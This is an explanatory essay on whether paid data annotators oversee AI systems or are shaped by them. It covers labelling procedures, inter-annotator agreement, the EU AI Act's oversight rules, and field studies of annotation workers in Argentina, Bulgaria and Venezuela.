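# Human-in-the-loop labour in machine learning: do annotators oversee AI systems or are they shaped by them?

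## What "human in the loop" means and what overseeing would require

Human-in-the-loop labour is the paid work people do inside machine-learning systems. They label the examples a model learns from, check its output, decide whether users' posts break a website's rules and rate chatbots' answers. Those who label, check or rate are called annotators; labour researchers use the broader term "data worker". Some annotators have jobs at outsourcing companies, which sell their work to clients. Others work from home through labour platforms, websites that hand out small paid tasks and manage workers largely through software.

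To a layperson, "human in the loop" suggests that somebody is watching the machine and could step in, and companies often use the phrase that way. Many labour researchers think the control runs in the other direction, with instructions, scores and software training workers to judge as the system requires. The disagreement is hard to settle in general, partly because the phrase covers jobs that give workers very different powers.

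### How a label gets into a model

In supervised learning, a very common form of machine learning, an algorithm receives inputs paired with correct outputs and infers a rule that links them. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) gives the example of teaching a computer to recognise dogs. The computer needs many photographs, each tagged "dog" or "other" by people, and after enough of them it can sort untagged photographs.

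The work starts with a requester, the company or research team that orders the labels. The requester decides what the model is for, chooses the labels and writes the annotation instructions, which define each label and settle hard cases. These arise even in dull tasks. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer by the British campaign group Privacy International, gives the example of annotators who mark clothing in photographs and need to know whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as a shirt. They can't tell from the photograph, because the answer depends on what the requester wants the model to do, and they may not know that. Drawing on a 2023 investigation by The Verge, the explainer describes Kenyan workers whose only clue to what a project was about was a code name such as "Pillbox Bratwurst".

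Annotators then label the items, often several people to an item, and reviewers or software check the results. Requesters commonly include test questions, which are items whose expected answers they have fixed in advance, so that software can score each worker automatically. Where annotators disagree, the requester may take the majority's label or let a senior reviewer decide. The resulting set of labels, which the requester treats as correct, is called the ground truth. The name is a little misleading, because a label becomes ground truth by going through this procedure, whether or not anyone has compared it with the facts.

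Developers train the model on one part of the ground truth and hold back another part to test it. An accuracy of 95% therefore means that the model matches the held-back labels 95% of the time. If the instructions count reflections as shirts, a model that ignores reflections will score worse than one that counts them, even if it would serve users better. Once a model is in use, people may check its outputs and correct some, and the loop is the path by which those corrections can return to training as new labels. Chatbot training uses a variant of this loop, in which annotators write sample answers and rank several answers from the model, and developers then train the model towards the answers that people preferred.

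### Agreement between annotators

A requester who already had the right answer for every item would not need annotators. Most quality checks therefore rest on something easier to measure, inter-annotator agreement: how often annotators give the same item the same label. Humans in the Loop, a social enterprise that sells annotation by refugees and other people from conflict-affected communities, recommends such measures in its guide to training data. One that it names is Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators and corrects for the agreement they would reach by luck:

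kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators sort 100 comments into "offensive" and "acceptable", each using each label half the time, and agree on 80 of them. If they had labelled at random, both would have chosen "offensive" for about 25 comments and "acceptable" for about another 25, so chance alone would give 50% agreement. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, meaning they achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

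Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. If each annotator calls 10 of the 100 comments offensive, but they choose entirely different ones, they still agree that the other 80 are acceptable. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is higher than their actual agreement of 0.80, so kappa falls slightly below zero.

Kappa measures consistency, not correctness. Two annotators who both follow a bad instruction exactly will score 1. A high value may occur because the annotators independently saw the same thing, or because each worked out what the requester wanted to hear. A low value can come from carelessness, vague instructions, or a comment that reasonable people read differently.

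### Four kinds of task, three meanings of the phrase

Tubaro and her co-authors studied French labour platforms in 2017 and 2018, using a questionnaire that 908 workers completed and interviews with workers, clients and platform owners. They found that this work serves three functions, which they call preparation, verification and impersonation. Preparation includes two kinds of task, making four in all.

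The first is generating data. Workers read short sentences aloud in French, or recorded five ways of asking a virtual assistant about the weather, to give a speech system voices and accents to learn from. The second is annotating data that already exists. Workers drew circles around the tomatoes in photographs of salads. One of them, a schoolteacher, worked out that the task was for some kind of nutrition software. Another, who was 25 and unemployed, couldn't make sense of the task but supposed it must be useful to somebody.

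Verifying outputs comes later, when a system is already on the market. A transcriber whom Tubaro and colleagues call J. spent six months listening to recordings, most of them 3 to 15 seconds long, of people talking to a virtual assistant. She checked the assistant's automatic transcripts against the recordings, corrected the mistakes and tagged noises that might explain them. The remaining task is standing in for the machine. Google Duplex, an assistant that telephoned restaurants to book tables, handed work to people when the software could not do it, and in May 2019 humans were making up to a quarter of its calls.

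Of these four groups, only the verifiers routinely see what a finished system does. The people who recorded sentences or circled tomatoes worked before there was a model to watch. This limits how many annotators could be overseers in any ordinary sense. The phrase "human in the loop" obscures that limit because it has at least three meanings.

In machine-learning research, "human in the loop" usually means that people supply labels. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes how such systems treat people as labelling "oracles". In a method called active learning, the algorithm picks the items it is least certain about from a large unlabelled set, sends them to a person, retrains on the answers and repeats the process. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) sets out much the same cycle and gives its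 aim as an accurate model at minimum cost. In this cycle, the algorithm chooses what the person labels. Natarajan and colleagues propose the name "AI-in-the-loop" for the opposite arrangement. In their example, a doctor prescribes steroids for a knee injury and an AI system warns that the patient has diabetes. The doctor weighs the warning against the patient's pain and decides.

In a second sense, the human in the loop checks single outputs, as J. did. So did the operators at Julie Desk, a French start-up whose software arranged meetings by email. By the company's own account, the software got about 80% of cases right, people corrected the other 20%, and no reply went to a client until an operator had approved it. This gives an operator real power over each email but no say in how the software works or whether the company should go on using it.

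The third meaning is a supervisor with authority over the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy rules in the EU's institutions, gives a similar definition. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) requires a person who monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The sense of oversight that matters for the dispute about annotators is the informed ability to judge a system's behaviour independently and to change or stop it.

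Readers who see the phrase in company material tend to take it in the third sense, and sellers have little reason to correct them. IBM's *What is human-in-the-loop?* defines the term as human involvement at some point in the workflow "to ensure accuracy, safety, accountability or ethical decision-making". Under that definition, a person who circles tomatoes could count as a safeguard of accountability. Uber, which also sells annotation services, advertises a labelling platform that combines automation with "human oversight". The humans correct labels, and their corrections train the software to work with less human help. The clearest case is a profile of the firm Humans in the Loop by IRCAI, an artificial intelligence research centre under the auspices of UNESCO. The profile describes refugees as "providing human supervision and oversight", then explains in the next sentence that they are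 paid to annotate and process datasets.

These descriptions are not necessarily dishonest, since labelling, checking and supervising all involve a person, a machine and a correction, and one job can shade into another. But Katzenbach, Pentzold and Viejo Otero (2024) observe in *Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges* that "human in the loop" in AI commonly refers to training data and human knowledge "at the service of machine learning".

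### The supervisor in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out fairly exactly what a supervisor of a "high-risk" AI system should be able to do. Annex III lists many of these systems by their use, such as hiring, credit scoring, student assessment, policing and asylum decisions. Others come under Annex I because they are part of products that EU safety law already regulates.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, a provider must supply such a system in a form that lets the people in charge of oversight do five things, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

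- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Annotators do not come under this provision merely because they labelled the data. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In a bank, that might be a credit officer. The Act covers annotation elsewhere, and the European Commission's *Article 10* page lists it under data governance with other preparatory operations such as cleaning and aggregation. The guide by Humans in the Loop makes the same division and treats annotation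 as a matter of data quality. A deployer could still assign oversight to someone who also annotates, and the protections would then apply to that person's oversight role.

Article 14 does not apply yet either. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed a set of rules that included those for high-risk systems. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of such systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

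So for the moment the Article is useful mainly as a demanding yardstick, and the EDPS doubts that people called overseers usually meet it. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40% of students ended up with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS also cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Oversight needs both authority and independent judgement, and a worker can lack either. Ofqual's advisers had no authority to act on their judgement, however good it was, while the radiologists made the final decision on each image but were influenced by the AI system's suggestions.

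### Two positions and four questions

The case for annotators as the human check on AI starts with models' dependence on them. The labels are a supervised model's only standard of right and wrong, and a mistake that people correct can later become a training example. J. knew that her corrections would help engineers stop the assistant from repeating its errors. The firm Humans in the Loop also argues that people from different countries and with different experience of institutions notice gaps and biases that a homogeneous team misses. In chatbot training, the annotators' influence may go deeper. Rani and Williams, two International Labour Organization researchers who are otherwise severe critics of the industry, write in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (2026) that ranking answers embeds the annotators' own values and cultural biases in the model.

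This is a good argument that annotators have influence, but it shows oversight only if they know what the system is for, judge it by standards that don't simply come from the requester, and can raise objections that the requester must act on.

The opposing position starts from the conditions of the work. The requester fixes the permitted answers before the annotator sees an item. Test questions and reviewers reward the expected label, and a timer may leave no time to reconsider. Rani and Williams report that some content moderators must process an item every 50 seconds. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys they draw on, more than half of the data workers in India and up to half in Kenya had an education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Rani and Williams say employers used these skills for mechanical validation, annotation or moderation, which they describe as deskilling. Katzenbach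 and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, add that people who work with AI systems tend to conform to them, becoming more accurate on the task but contributing less of the knowledge that only they had.

Much of this evidence, however, concerns what workers do under pressure, and a person can give the expected answer all day while thinking it foolish. The claim that the system has reshaped someone is about how that person sees, thinks or feels, so it needs different evidence.

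The two positions are also less opposed than they sound. An annotator might greatly affect a model without overseeing it, and might be changed by the work at the same time. Four questions help distinguish these possibilities in a given case.

1. Who sets the categories? In most commercial projects the requester does, and fieldwork in Argentina, Bulgaria and Venezuela has looked at what that means for the workers. But annotators may propose a label, redraw a boundary between two labels, or decide what is worth asking about in the first place.
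2. Can the worker refuse or correct them? An "unclear" button counts for little if pressing it costs money. Rani and Williams ask for rules that would let workers flag ambiguous data without automatic pay deductions or lower quality scores, which suggests that many cannot do so now.
3. Does the worker's judgement change the system? A single label may vanish in a majority vote. It may alter the model slightly, together with thousands of others. Or a worker's objection may lead the requester to rewrite the instructions or withdraw the product. Only the last of these comes near to oversight.
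4. How deep does any effect on the worker go?

Answering the last question requires three terms. Compliance is giving the answer the requester expects, regardless of one's own view. A shift in judgement is coming to see the item differently during the task because of instructions, scores or machine suggestions. A lasting change is a change in a worker's beliefs, skills or health that persists outside the task. An annotator who tags the mirrored shirt as clothing but privately considers this absurd is complying. If the reflection looks like clothing to her after a few hundred photographs, her judgement has shifted. If she still sees rooms that way at home months after the project ended, the change has lasted. Lasting changes can be welcome, such as a new skill, or very harmful. Rani and Williams mention reports of chronic insomnia and panic attacks among moderators in Kenya.

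Each of the three requires different evidence. Labels that match the instructions show at most that the worker complied. To detect a shift, a researcher has to find out what the worker would have said without the instructions or the suggestion, for example by giving the same items to a second group who work without them. The researcher also has to rule out that the first group is merely complying. To detect a lasting change, the researcher has to test workers outside the task and some time later, preferably comparing them with similar people who never did the work. Compliance and a shift are hardest to tell apart when annotators review labels suggested by a machine, because an annotator who clicks "accept" may have been persuaded or may only want to get to the next item.

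## Annotation instructions in Argentina, Bulgaria and Venezuela

Most annotators choose labels from a list that somebody else wrote. Two linked field studies traced how these labels are created and what happens when workers disagree with them. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) report on several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two outsourcing companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and on 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer-vision specialists. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) continued the work at the Argentine company and added three labour platforms with workers in Venezuela. Several interviewees appear in both studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

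Both companies practise "impact sourcing", meaning they recruit people from poor or vulnerable groups and sell their work at low prices. The one in Buenos Aires, which later papers call Alamo, had about 200 data workers in its office, mostly young people from slums and very poor neighbourhoods. They had regular salaries, which is unusual in this industry, but earned the legal minimum of about $1.70 an hour, which left them well below the poverty line. Action Data, in Sofia, was much smaller, with three salaried employees and a pool of about 60 freelancers who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East. It paid the freelancers by the picture or by the annotation.

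### How a client's wish becomes a label

The process starts well before an annotator opens an image. Dean, an engineer at a computer-vision company in Berlin, told Miceli and Posada that his firm turns what its customers want into a list of labels. He defined noise in the data as "what doesn't fit your guidelines".

In one project at Action Data, a Spanish client sent photographs of damaged cars. Eva, the company's founder, thought the client was building an app for reporting damage to an insurer or a car-rental firm, but she wasn't certain. Ali, who ran the project day to day, didn't know what the labels were for and hadn't asked, because clients' instructions normally contained everything he needed. The client supplied the software and a PDF with step-by-step directions. For each photograph, an annotator picked the damaged part from a list in the sidebar (a door, a tyre, the bonnet), drew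 a polygon around the damage, and classified its type and severity. The researchers could not publish the details of the labels because the client considered them a commercial advantage.

That left the annotators to decide where a scratch ended and how bad it was, and Action Data also tried to make those decisions consistent. Eva called five annotators to the office and explained the instructions in English while Ali translated into Arabic. Each then tried the task while Ali walked round and answered questions. Once they were working from home, Ali reviewed their pictures daily and called them back to the office if their polygons were poor or their labels visibly disagreed. Eva said such "alignment meetings" served "the standardization of everyone's understanding". She thought most labelling errors came from unclear requirements or from people reading the same image differently, and few from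 laziness.

There is a good case for such uniformity, because two annotators who grade the same dent differently give a model contradictory training data. The fieldwork found that both companies achieved it by referring doubts upward. Annotators asked their superiors more often than they talked things over among themselves. Elisabeth, a reviewer at Alamo, took hard questions to her team leader, who could pass them to the quality department, which could pass them to the client for a final decision. People at both companies, and managers at larger firms in Iraq, Kenya and India, described quality to the researchers in similar terms, as doing what the client expects.

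One job showed how far Alamo's staff relied on the client, because the client gave them no labels. A large local corporation had sent the same trial job to several annotation companies and meant to hire the best. The team had to watch camera footage from a petrol station, count the vehicles by type, and choose the categories themselves. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst started on the first video, which was an hour long. Some of them lost count within minutes, so the leader suggested settling the categories first. They agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. As they watched, annotators proposed pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the leader and the analyst approved these. Questions arose about whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category.

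Nati, the quality analyst, said that the team answered such questions by trying "to guess what the client would value the most", rather than by asking what was useful or what they saw. Elisabeth said that the team wasn't used to this kind of ambiguity. She remembered being entirely sure of her reading on an earlier project until the client rejected it, and then concluding that she had been wrong all along.

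In the third project, annotators in Sofia labelled faces for a client's facial recognition model for mobile phones. The images looked like photos from someone's phone, including selfies, family groups and a child holding a cat. The instructions fitted in an email. Annotators drew a box around each face and recorded the person's sex, age band and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. They also added five keywords of their choice to each image. The ethnicity list has separate labels for three East Asian countries but no obvious one for people from the Middle East, where the annotators came from.

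The researcher found these judgements hard and kept asking how anyone could make them. The question puzzled Ali. He said the job was easy, pointed to the email, then zoomed in on a face to show wrinkles that the researcher could barely see. He said nobody had asked him about the project. The other annotators also found the labels straightforward. Eva considered the project one of her company's more controversial ones but doubted that clients would spend time or money on questions of bias. Anna, an intern who was assessing the company's social impact, suspected that clients would rather have a supplier "that doesn't ask too many questions". She also thought the company lacked the words to explain race and gender to refugees with a different mother tongue.

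### Symbolic power and the blame for biased labels

Miceli and colleagues interpret these scenes using the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the ability to make one's own way of sorting the world pass for the way the world is. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif*, a plain-language companion to the 2022 study, mentions the history of the United States census, which illustrates the idea. In 1790 the census sorted people into slaves, free whites and all other free persons. In 2020 it offered fifteen options for race and two for ethnicity. In either year, somebody reading the form could easily take the list for a description of the population, although officials had chosen the categories and could have chosen others.

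Bourdieu calls such classifications arbitrary, meaning that nothing in nature requires them and that they reflect the interests of whoever has the power to set them. In his account, they work when people accept the authority of those who classify and fail to notice that the classification is a choice. The researchers believe they saw both at the two companies. Annotators mostly found the labels self-evident and took for granted that the client, who was paying and knew the product, also knew best what an image showed.

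Miceli and her co-authors argue that annotators have little room to put a bias into the data on their own, because they choose labels from a client's list, follow the client's instructions and have several layers of reviewers above them. Much earlier research instead attributed biased data to annotators' prejudices and tried to detect and correct them. In the Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision*, a 2021 article for general readers, Miceli and Schuessler say that differences in power shape datasets "much more than annotators' subjectivities". Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, go further and ask researchers to talk about power instead of bias.

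The argument is clearly right about the categories. Annotators in Sofia had to put each face into one of seven, whatever their own views, and a study that looked only for annotators' prejudices would have missed the problem with the categories themselves. But nobody measured whether the instructions affected the labels "much more" than the annotators did. To find out, a researcher would have to give the same pictures to many annotators under several sets of instructions and see whether the answers varied more with the person or with the instructions. The face project also left annotators more room for judgement than the argument suggests. The client's email did not explain how to tell a Latino face from a Caucasian one, and annotators could choose the five keywords freely. Two people could therefore follow every instruction and still be guided by quite different prejudices in making those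 choices.

### The dispositif, or what holds the labels in place

Symbolic power explains why a worker might not notice that a category is somebody's choice, but it is less useful for explaining why a worker who does notice uses the category anyway. For the 2022 study, Miceli and Posada turned to another French thinker, Michel Foucault, and his word *dispositif*, which English translators often render as "apparatus". A dispositif is a whole set of statements, habits, rules and objects that together make one way of acting normal and the alternatives difficult. In the prison, Foucault's best-known subject, laws and theories of punishment work together with the timetable, the guards' routines and the walls, and none of them would be enough alone. Foucault thought that a dispositif forms in answer to an urgent need, which Miceli and Posada take here to be the AI industry's demand for more and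 cheaper data.

They studied the three kinds of element with different methods. They analysed 210 instruction documents to study what requesters write. To study what people do, they drew on 55 interviews with 41 workers, six managers and eight people who order data work. To study the objects, they watched annotators at Alamo and signed up on the platforms to do tasks themselves. The platforms' names are invented. Clickrating mostly offered work on search engines, Tasksource specialised in images for self-driving cars and household devices, and Workerhub offered a mixture of tasks, including a lot of content moderation.

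#### Fixed categories and the leftover "other"

In one task, workers had to classify faces in photographs by race. The options were White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, and Ambiguous, which was only for people whose race the worker could not identify. Many of the Latin American workers said these categories made no sense to them. The categories came from a US company and followed American ideas of race, which fit poorly with how people in Venezuela or Argentina describe themselves and one another. Other tasks contained smaller American assumptions. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, and the only examples of a mail truck were from the US Postal Service.

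Hate speech was harder to label, because the requester's definition could contradict what seemed plainly true to the worker. One set of instructions defined it as an attack on people because of a "protected attribute", an idea that Miceli and Posada trace to US anti-discrimination law. Caste and economic class fall outside that law, so contempt for the poor might not count. Gonzalo, a Workerhub worker, said that the examples covered only simple cases. He had to interpret the rest himself, he said, and the requesters would mark him wrong if his interpretation differed from theirs. He said that a sentence about kicking Latinos out would not count as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. In a task on racist images, the researchers came across a cartoon of figures in Jewish skullcaps inside a heated oven. The requester had told workers not to label such material racist.

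Miceli and Posada suggest that requesters choose these definitions to reduce their legal risk. This is plausible, but they infer it from the documents, and the requesters they interviewed may not have written those documents.

On the platforms, most classification tasks offered only two answers, such as yes or no, or human or non-human. Where there was a third option, it was usually for errors. In a task on gender, the choices were male, female and other, and "other" meant that there was no face in the box. Annotators who couldn't tell, or who thought neither word fitted, had no way to record that. For ambiguous search queries, one requester told workers to consider only the dominant meanings unless they had a compelling reason to do otherwise. Its example was "apple", which in the United States may be a computer brand, a fruit or a music company, but the dominant meaning depends on where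 one lives.

Requesters did revise their lists. In a road-scene task, one set of instructions covered pedestrians who sat on the ground but omitted people who lie there, as many homeless people do. The omission mattered because the images were for training vehicles. A later update added a label for them. But platform workers could rarely send comments to a requester, so if they noticed such a gap, they usually had to wait for the requester to notice it too.

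#### Bans, alignment meetings and boot camps

The instructions often contained threats. One requester began by saying that it valued workers' individual opinions, and ended by warning that those who gave low-quality responses "will be banned and not paid". Quality here meant agreement with the requester. Miceli and Posada describe three checks by which the platforms' software measured it:

- It showed a worker the same item again later and treated a different answer as a sign of spam.
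- It slipped in test questions.
- It compared the worker's answers with those of others and took the most common one as correct.

Their account of the last check draws partly on observations of a different platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers on Tasksource and Workerhub could see their accuracy score at the top of the screen, much as staff at annotation companies have numerical targets. None of these checks can distinguish a careless answer from a considered disagreement.

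The platforms paid out only once a worker had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, so a worker whose account was banned before then lost the money. Juan, who worked on Workerhub, found one day that he could not log in. He believed his accuracy was high, and he never learned the reason. He said he hadn't asked on the platform's official chat channel because people who asked questions there got banned as well. He opened a new account with the same email address, worked for a week, and lost that week's pay when the platform shut him out again. Every platform worker in the study reported frequent bans from tasks.

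Alamo did not put such threats in writing. Managers and team leaders passed on the requester's instructions and held a meeting for what a quality analyst called "criteria alignment", to see "that we all think in the same way". Reviewers then checked the labels and consulted the instructions or the client about any inconsistencies. Unlike platform workers, Alamo's annotators could ask someone questions in conversation. But their objections had to go through the same managers and team leaders, and according to Miceli and Posada they hardly ever reached the requester.

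Managers sometimes also had to persuade reluctant annotators. Alamo's largest client, an e-commerce corporation, wanted to train software to recognise fake identity documents. The instructions it drafted with Alamo's managers required annotators to photograph their own identity cards and those of relatives. Some annotators were uneasy. A manager recalled having to convince them that nothing bad would happen to the documents, without revealing much about the client's idea, because the company had signed a confidentiality agreement. The annotators signed consent forms and did the work.

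Tasksource trained its workers before they could earn anything. Coaches from Latin America ran unpaid, week-long online courses called "boot camps", which were followed by an evaluation period. A worker called Cecilia said the message was "you have to think like a machine and not like a human". The coaches justified this by saying that if a worker labels a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car will learn to treat it as one, and if the self-driving car then crashes into a police car, the worker is at fault.

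Miceli and Posada hear military overtones in "boot camp" and conclude that the course conditioned people to obey without question. The police-car story is more mixed. Workers learned from it what their labels were for, which is more than Ali knew about the damaged cars, and a person can reasonably follow a strict rule once she understands why it matters. But the story assigned blame unfairly. The workers had not written the list of labels or decided how to test the car, and they could not stop anyone from selling it, yet the coaches told them to think of a crash as their own mistake.

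#### Menus and money

The software enforced the list of labels. Annotators chose from a drop-down menu or a sidebar, and on all three platforms they could neither alter the labels nor suggest new ones. At Alamo, the client chose the annotation tool. Some commercial tools let a project's owner give annotators the right to add labels, but in the many projects they observed at Alamo, the researchers saw workers help create the categories only once. Annotators who objected to the list had no place in the tool to record their objection. Clickrating was a partial exception, because workers who assessed a search engine's results could write comments, although a timer ran while they did so.

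These pressures weigh more on workers who can't afford to leave. Venezuelan interviewees earned between $15 and $60 a week from data work, with an average of about $20. They put the minimum wage in March 2021 at around $1 a month. Inflation had made salaries in local currency nearly worthless, and Rodrigo had left a job as an IT consultant because the platforms were his only way to earn dollars. Olivia had diabetes, paid for her own insulin and was afraid to go out during the pandemic. The platform was her only income, and she said she could not risk losing it. When asked how she chose tasks, Carolina said she took whatever the platform made available in Venezuela.

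Natalia, a project manager at Alamo, said the company preferred to hire somebody else if an interview suggested that a candidate could find an opportunity elsewhere. This policy had a charitable aim, and the interviewees were glad of the work. Several were proud to have a desk job after years of informal cleaning or building work, and some were the first in their family to have one. But choosing people with no alternative also produces a workforce with a lot to lose by arguing.

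A larger survey suggests how much this dependence varies. In *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 214 platform workers in Venezuela and 220 in Argentina, recruited by offering the questionnaire as a paid task. Data work was the main income of 75% of the Venezuelans and 31% of the Argentines. The money went on necessities for 68% of the Venezuelans and 20% of the Argentines, while more than half of the Argentines saved it. If dependence produces compliance, Argentine platform workers should be more willing to skip a task they find absurd or to risk a bad score. Neither the survey nor the two field studies tested this, so the evidence for the causal claim is what workers such as Olivia say about their own reasons, which is convincing but limited.

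### Guides, warnings and bargaining

Tasksource and Clickrating gave instructions only in English, which most of the interviewees knew poorly, and Workerhub's automatic translations contained errors. Experienced workers therefore wrote their own guides in Spanish and shared them in social media groups. The guides translated the labels and examples and explained when to use them. One guide, for a Workerhub task on hate speech, opened with tips for avoiding a ban and warned readers that they would still have to learn by doing the task.

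Workers also used Facebook and WhatsApp groups to warn one another. Yolima, who worked for Tasksource, said that members shared alerts about tasks with a bug that would mark a worker as mistaken even if she had done everything correctly. The workers knew about the fault before the requester did. In a different arrangement they might have reported it and seen it fixed, but here they used what they knew to avoid the tasks. According to Tubaro and colleagues, some Venezuelans pretended to live in a neighbouring country to see more tasks by disguising their location, although most platforms forbid it.

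So the control was far from total, but much of the resistance did not change the labels. The Spanish guides helped the requesters by providing, for free, the translation they had neglected and by teaching people to give the expected answers. Miceli and Posada observed that many groups offered guides so that members' answers would not differ from the majority's. In a task with such a guide, a majority vote or a high kappa may measure little more than how widely the guide has circulated.

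Alamo's employees won permanent contracts by organising and demanding them. In 2019, Elisabeth said that they were negotiating for a better healthcare plan and the option of working from home, which other departments already had. The company allowed home working in 2020, probably in part because of the pandemic. These negotiations were about the terms of employment, and neither study reports any about what a label should mean.

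The strongest exception to the requesters' control over categories is a job in which Alamo's team devised its own. Miceli and Posada describe a vehicle-labelling project, apparently the petrol-station trial, in which the client wanted the names in "neutral" Spanish, free of Argentine idiom. The team spent a lot of time discussing which words the client would consider neutral. The annotators had real influence, since they proposed pick-ups and SUVs and these categories went onto the list. But they used it cautiously because they didn't know why the client wanted the vehicles counted. Had they known, they could have argued about which categories would serve that purpose, instead of only guessing what the client would like.

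### Compliance or a shift in judgement

Both studies contain ample evidence of compliance. Workers described following instructions that they thought wrong, arbitrary or confusing, and they gave clear reasons for doing so. Their testimony also makes it unlikely that they had come to share the requester's view. Gonzalo had his own view of what was hateful. Rodolfo disliked Tasksource because it could expel people who had followed the instructions to the letter, but he still distinguished between what was right and what the platform accepted as right. Yolima kept losing marks on pictures of bathrooms because the American labels did not match the fittings of a Venezuelan home. "That was a shower for me," she said, "but it was something else" for the platform. She could learn to choose the platform's label while still believing that the picture showed a shower.

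The better evidence for a shift comes from the companies. Ali is so confident about the faces that he sounds as if he has come to see them in the client's categories. But the researchers met him after he had started the project, and nobody knows what he would have said before. He may always have thought that you can tell age and ethnicity from a face. Miceli and colleagues say that the labels mostly seemed to match annotators' own perceptions, and if they matched from the start, those perceptions didn't shift. Ali may also have meant by "easy" that the instructions were clear, since he began by showing the email when asked how he could tell.

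Elisabeth's story comes closer to the evidence needed, because it describes her view before and after a correction. She was sure, the client corrected her, and she decided that she had been wrong. There is no record of what she had been wrong about. If the client wanted vans counted as trucks, a team that counted them separately had only misjudged the client's wishes, and Elisabeth could accept the correction without seeing vans any differently. But if she had read an expression as angry and had come to see it as sad after the client insisted it was, the correction would have changed how she saw the expression.

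Bourdieu's theory is similarly hard to apply to the annotators' deference, because it depends on people overlooking that a classification is somebody's choice. When asked what they did when unsure, most of Alamo's workers said they followed the requester because it knew what system it was developing and how it planned to sell it. They recognised that the classifications were the requester's choice and had a sensible reason to go along with them. Similarly, we wouldn't normally say that a publisher had taken over a translator's sense of language because she deferred to its house style.

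Cecilia's words are excellent evidence of what her trainers wanted the boot camp to achieve, but they don't show whether it succeeded. Miceli and Posada write that the goal of the dispositif is to create a specific type of worker, obedient, dependent and cut off from the rest of the production chain. This is well supported as a description of what the arrangements reward. Whether people who work under them for a year come to think differently is a separate question, on which later theory has tended to go beyond the evidence. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds on the 2020 study and adds another of Bourdieu's concepts, *habitus*, the durable principles that organise people's conduct and determine what they find thinkable. A new habitus would be a very deep and lasting change. But the paper synthesises earlier research, and the researchers who studied Alamo, Action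 Data and the platforms did not look for such a change.

A fairly simple direct test would have been to show the photographs to the annotators and to Middle Eastern refugees who had never worked for Action Data, and ask both groups to describe the people in their own words. If only the annotators spoke of Caucasians and Latinos, that would suggest a shift. But the fieldwork was meant to find out who decides, and watching a team at work was the right method for that.

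How the researchers recruited interviewees also affects what the interviews can show. The Venezuelan platforms gave them no help, so they posted a call in popular workers' groups on Facebook and Discord, with the moderators' permission, and asked the people who replied to suggest others. Every Venezuelan interviewee therefore had some connection to such groups. This probably exaggerates how much workers help each other, and perhaps how many grievances they have, since people who have just lost an account are likely to turn to a group. The survey by Tubaro and colleagues, which recruited differently, gives some support to the finding of mutual help, because Venezuelans in it were more likely than any other nationality to talk to fellow data workers and join online groups. In Brazil, only 22% took part in such groups, mostly without contributing, so the Venezuelan pattern may not hold elsewhere.

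The interviews at the companies were probably distorted in the opposite direction, towards understating disagreement. Miceli and colleagues had chosen impact-sourcing firms partly because these were the most willing to have them. Both companies required the researchers to sign confidentiality agreements before letting them in, and in Sofia the founder proposed the interviewees. The interviews there were in English, which most of the annotators spoke at a low to medium level, and some gave simplified answers as a result. Annotators who called the labels obvious were therefore often speaking a second language to a visitor their employer had approved, while those who said the labels were wrong were mostly speaking Spanish, from home, to someone the platform's operators knew nothing about. The tasks also differed, so the setting can't explain the whole contrast, but it is a good reason not to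 assume that the annotators in Sofia privately agreed with the labels just because they seemed calm about them.

The researchers later tried to bring the annotators' own views into the documents that govern their work. *Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes two and a half years of contact with the two companies, including workshops in late 2021. By then, Action Data had started a machine learning course for its workers, and Alamo had built internal wikis that explained its projects. Alamo's annotators said they often could not access the full versions and asked their managers to trust them with these. The managers answered that the information was sensitive and that clients often did not want everyone to see it.

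Alamo had negotiated for months over the terms of the workshops, including how many workers could attend and which ones. It repeatedly declined to invite a client and turned down a workers-only session, citing scheduling problems. Action Data, which by then sent most of its projects to annotators in Syria, agreed to a workers-only session and also brought in a client. On the second day, three researchers from a Nordic university met the annotators who were labelling their thermal video. The researchers were building a system to raise the alarm when somebody fell into a harbour.

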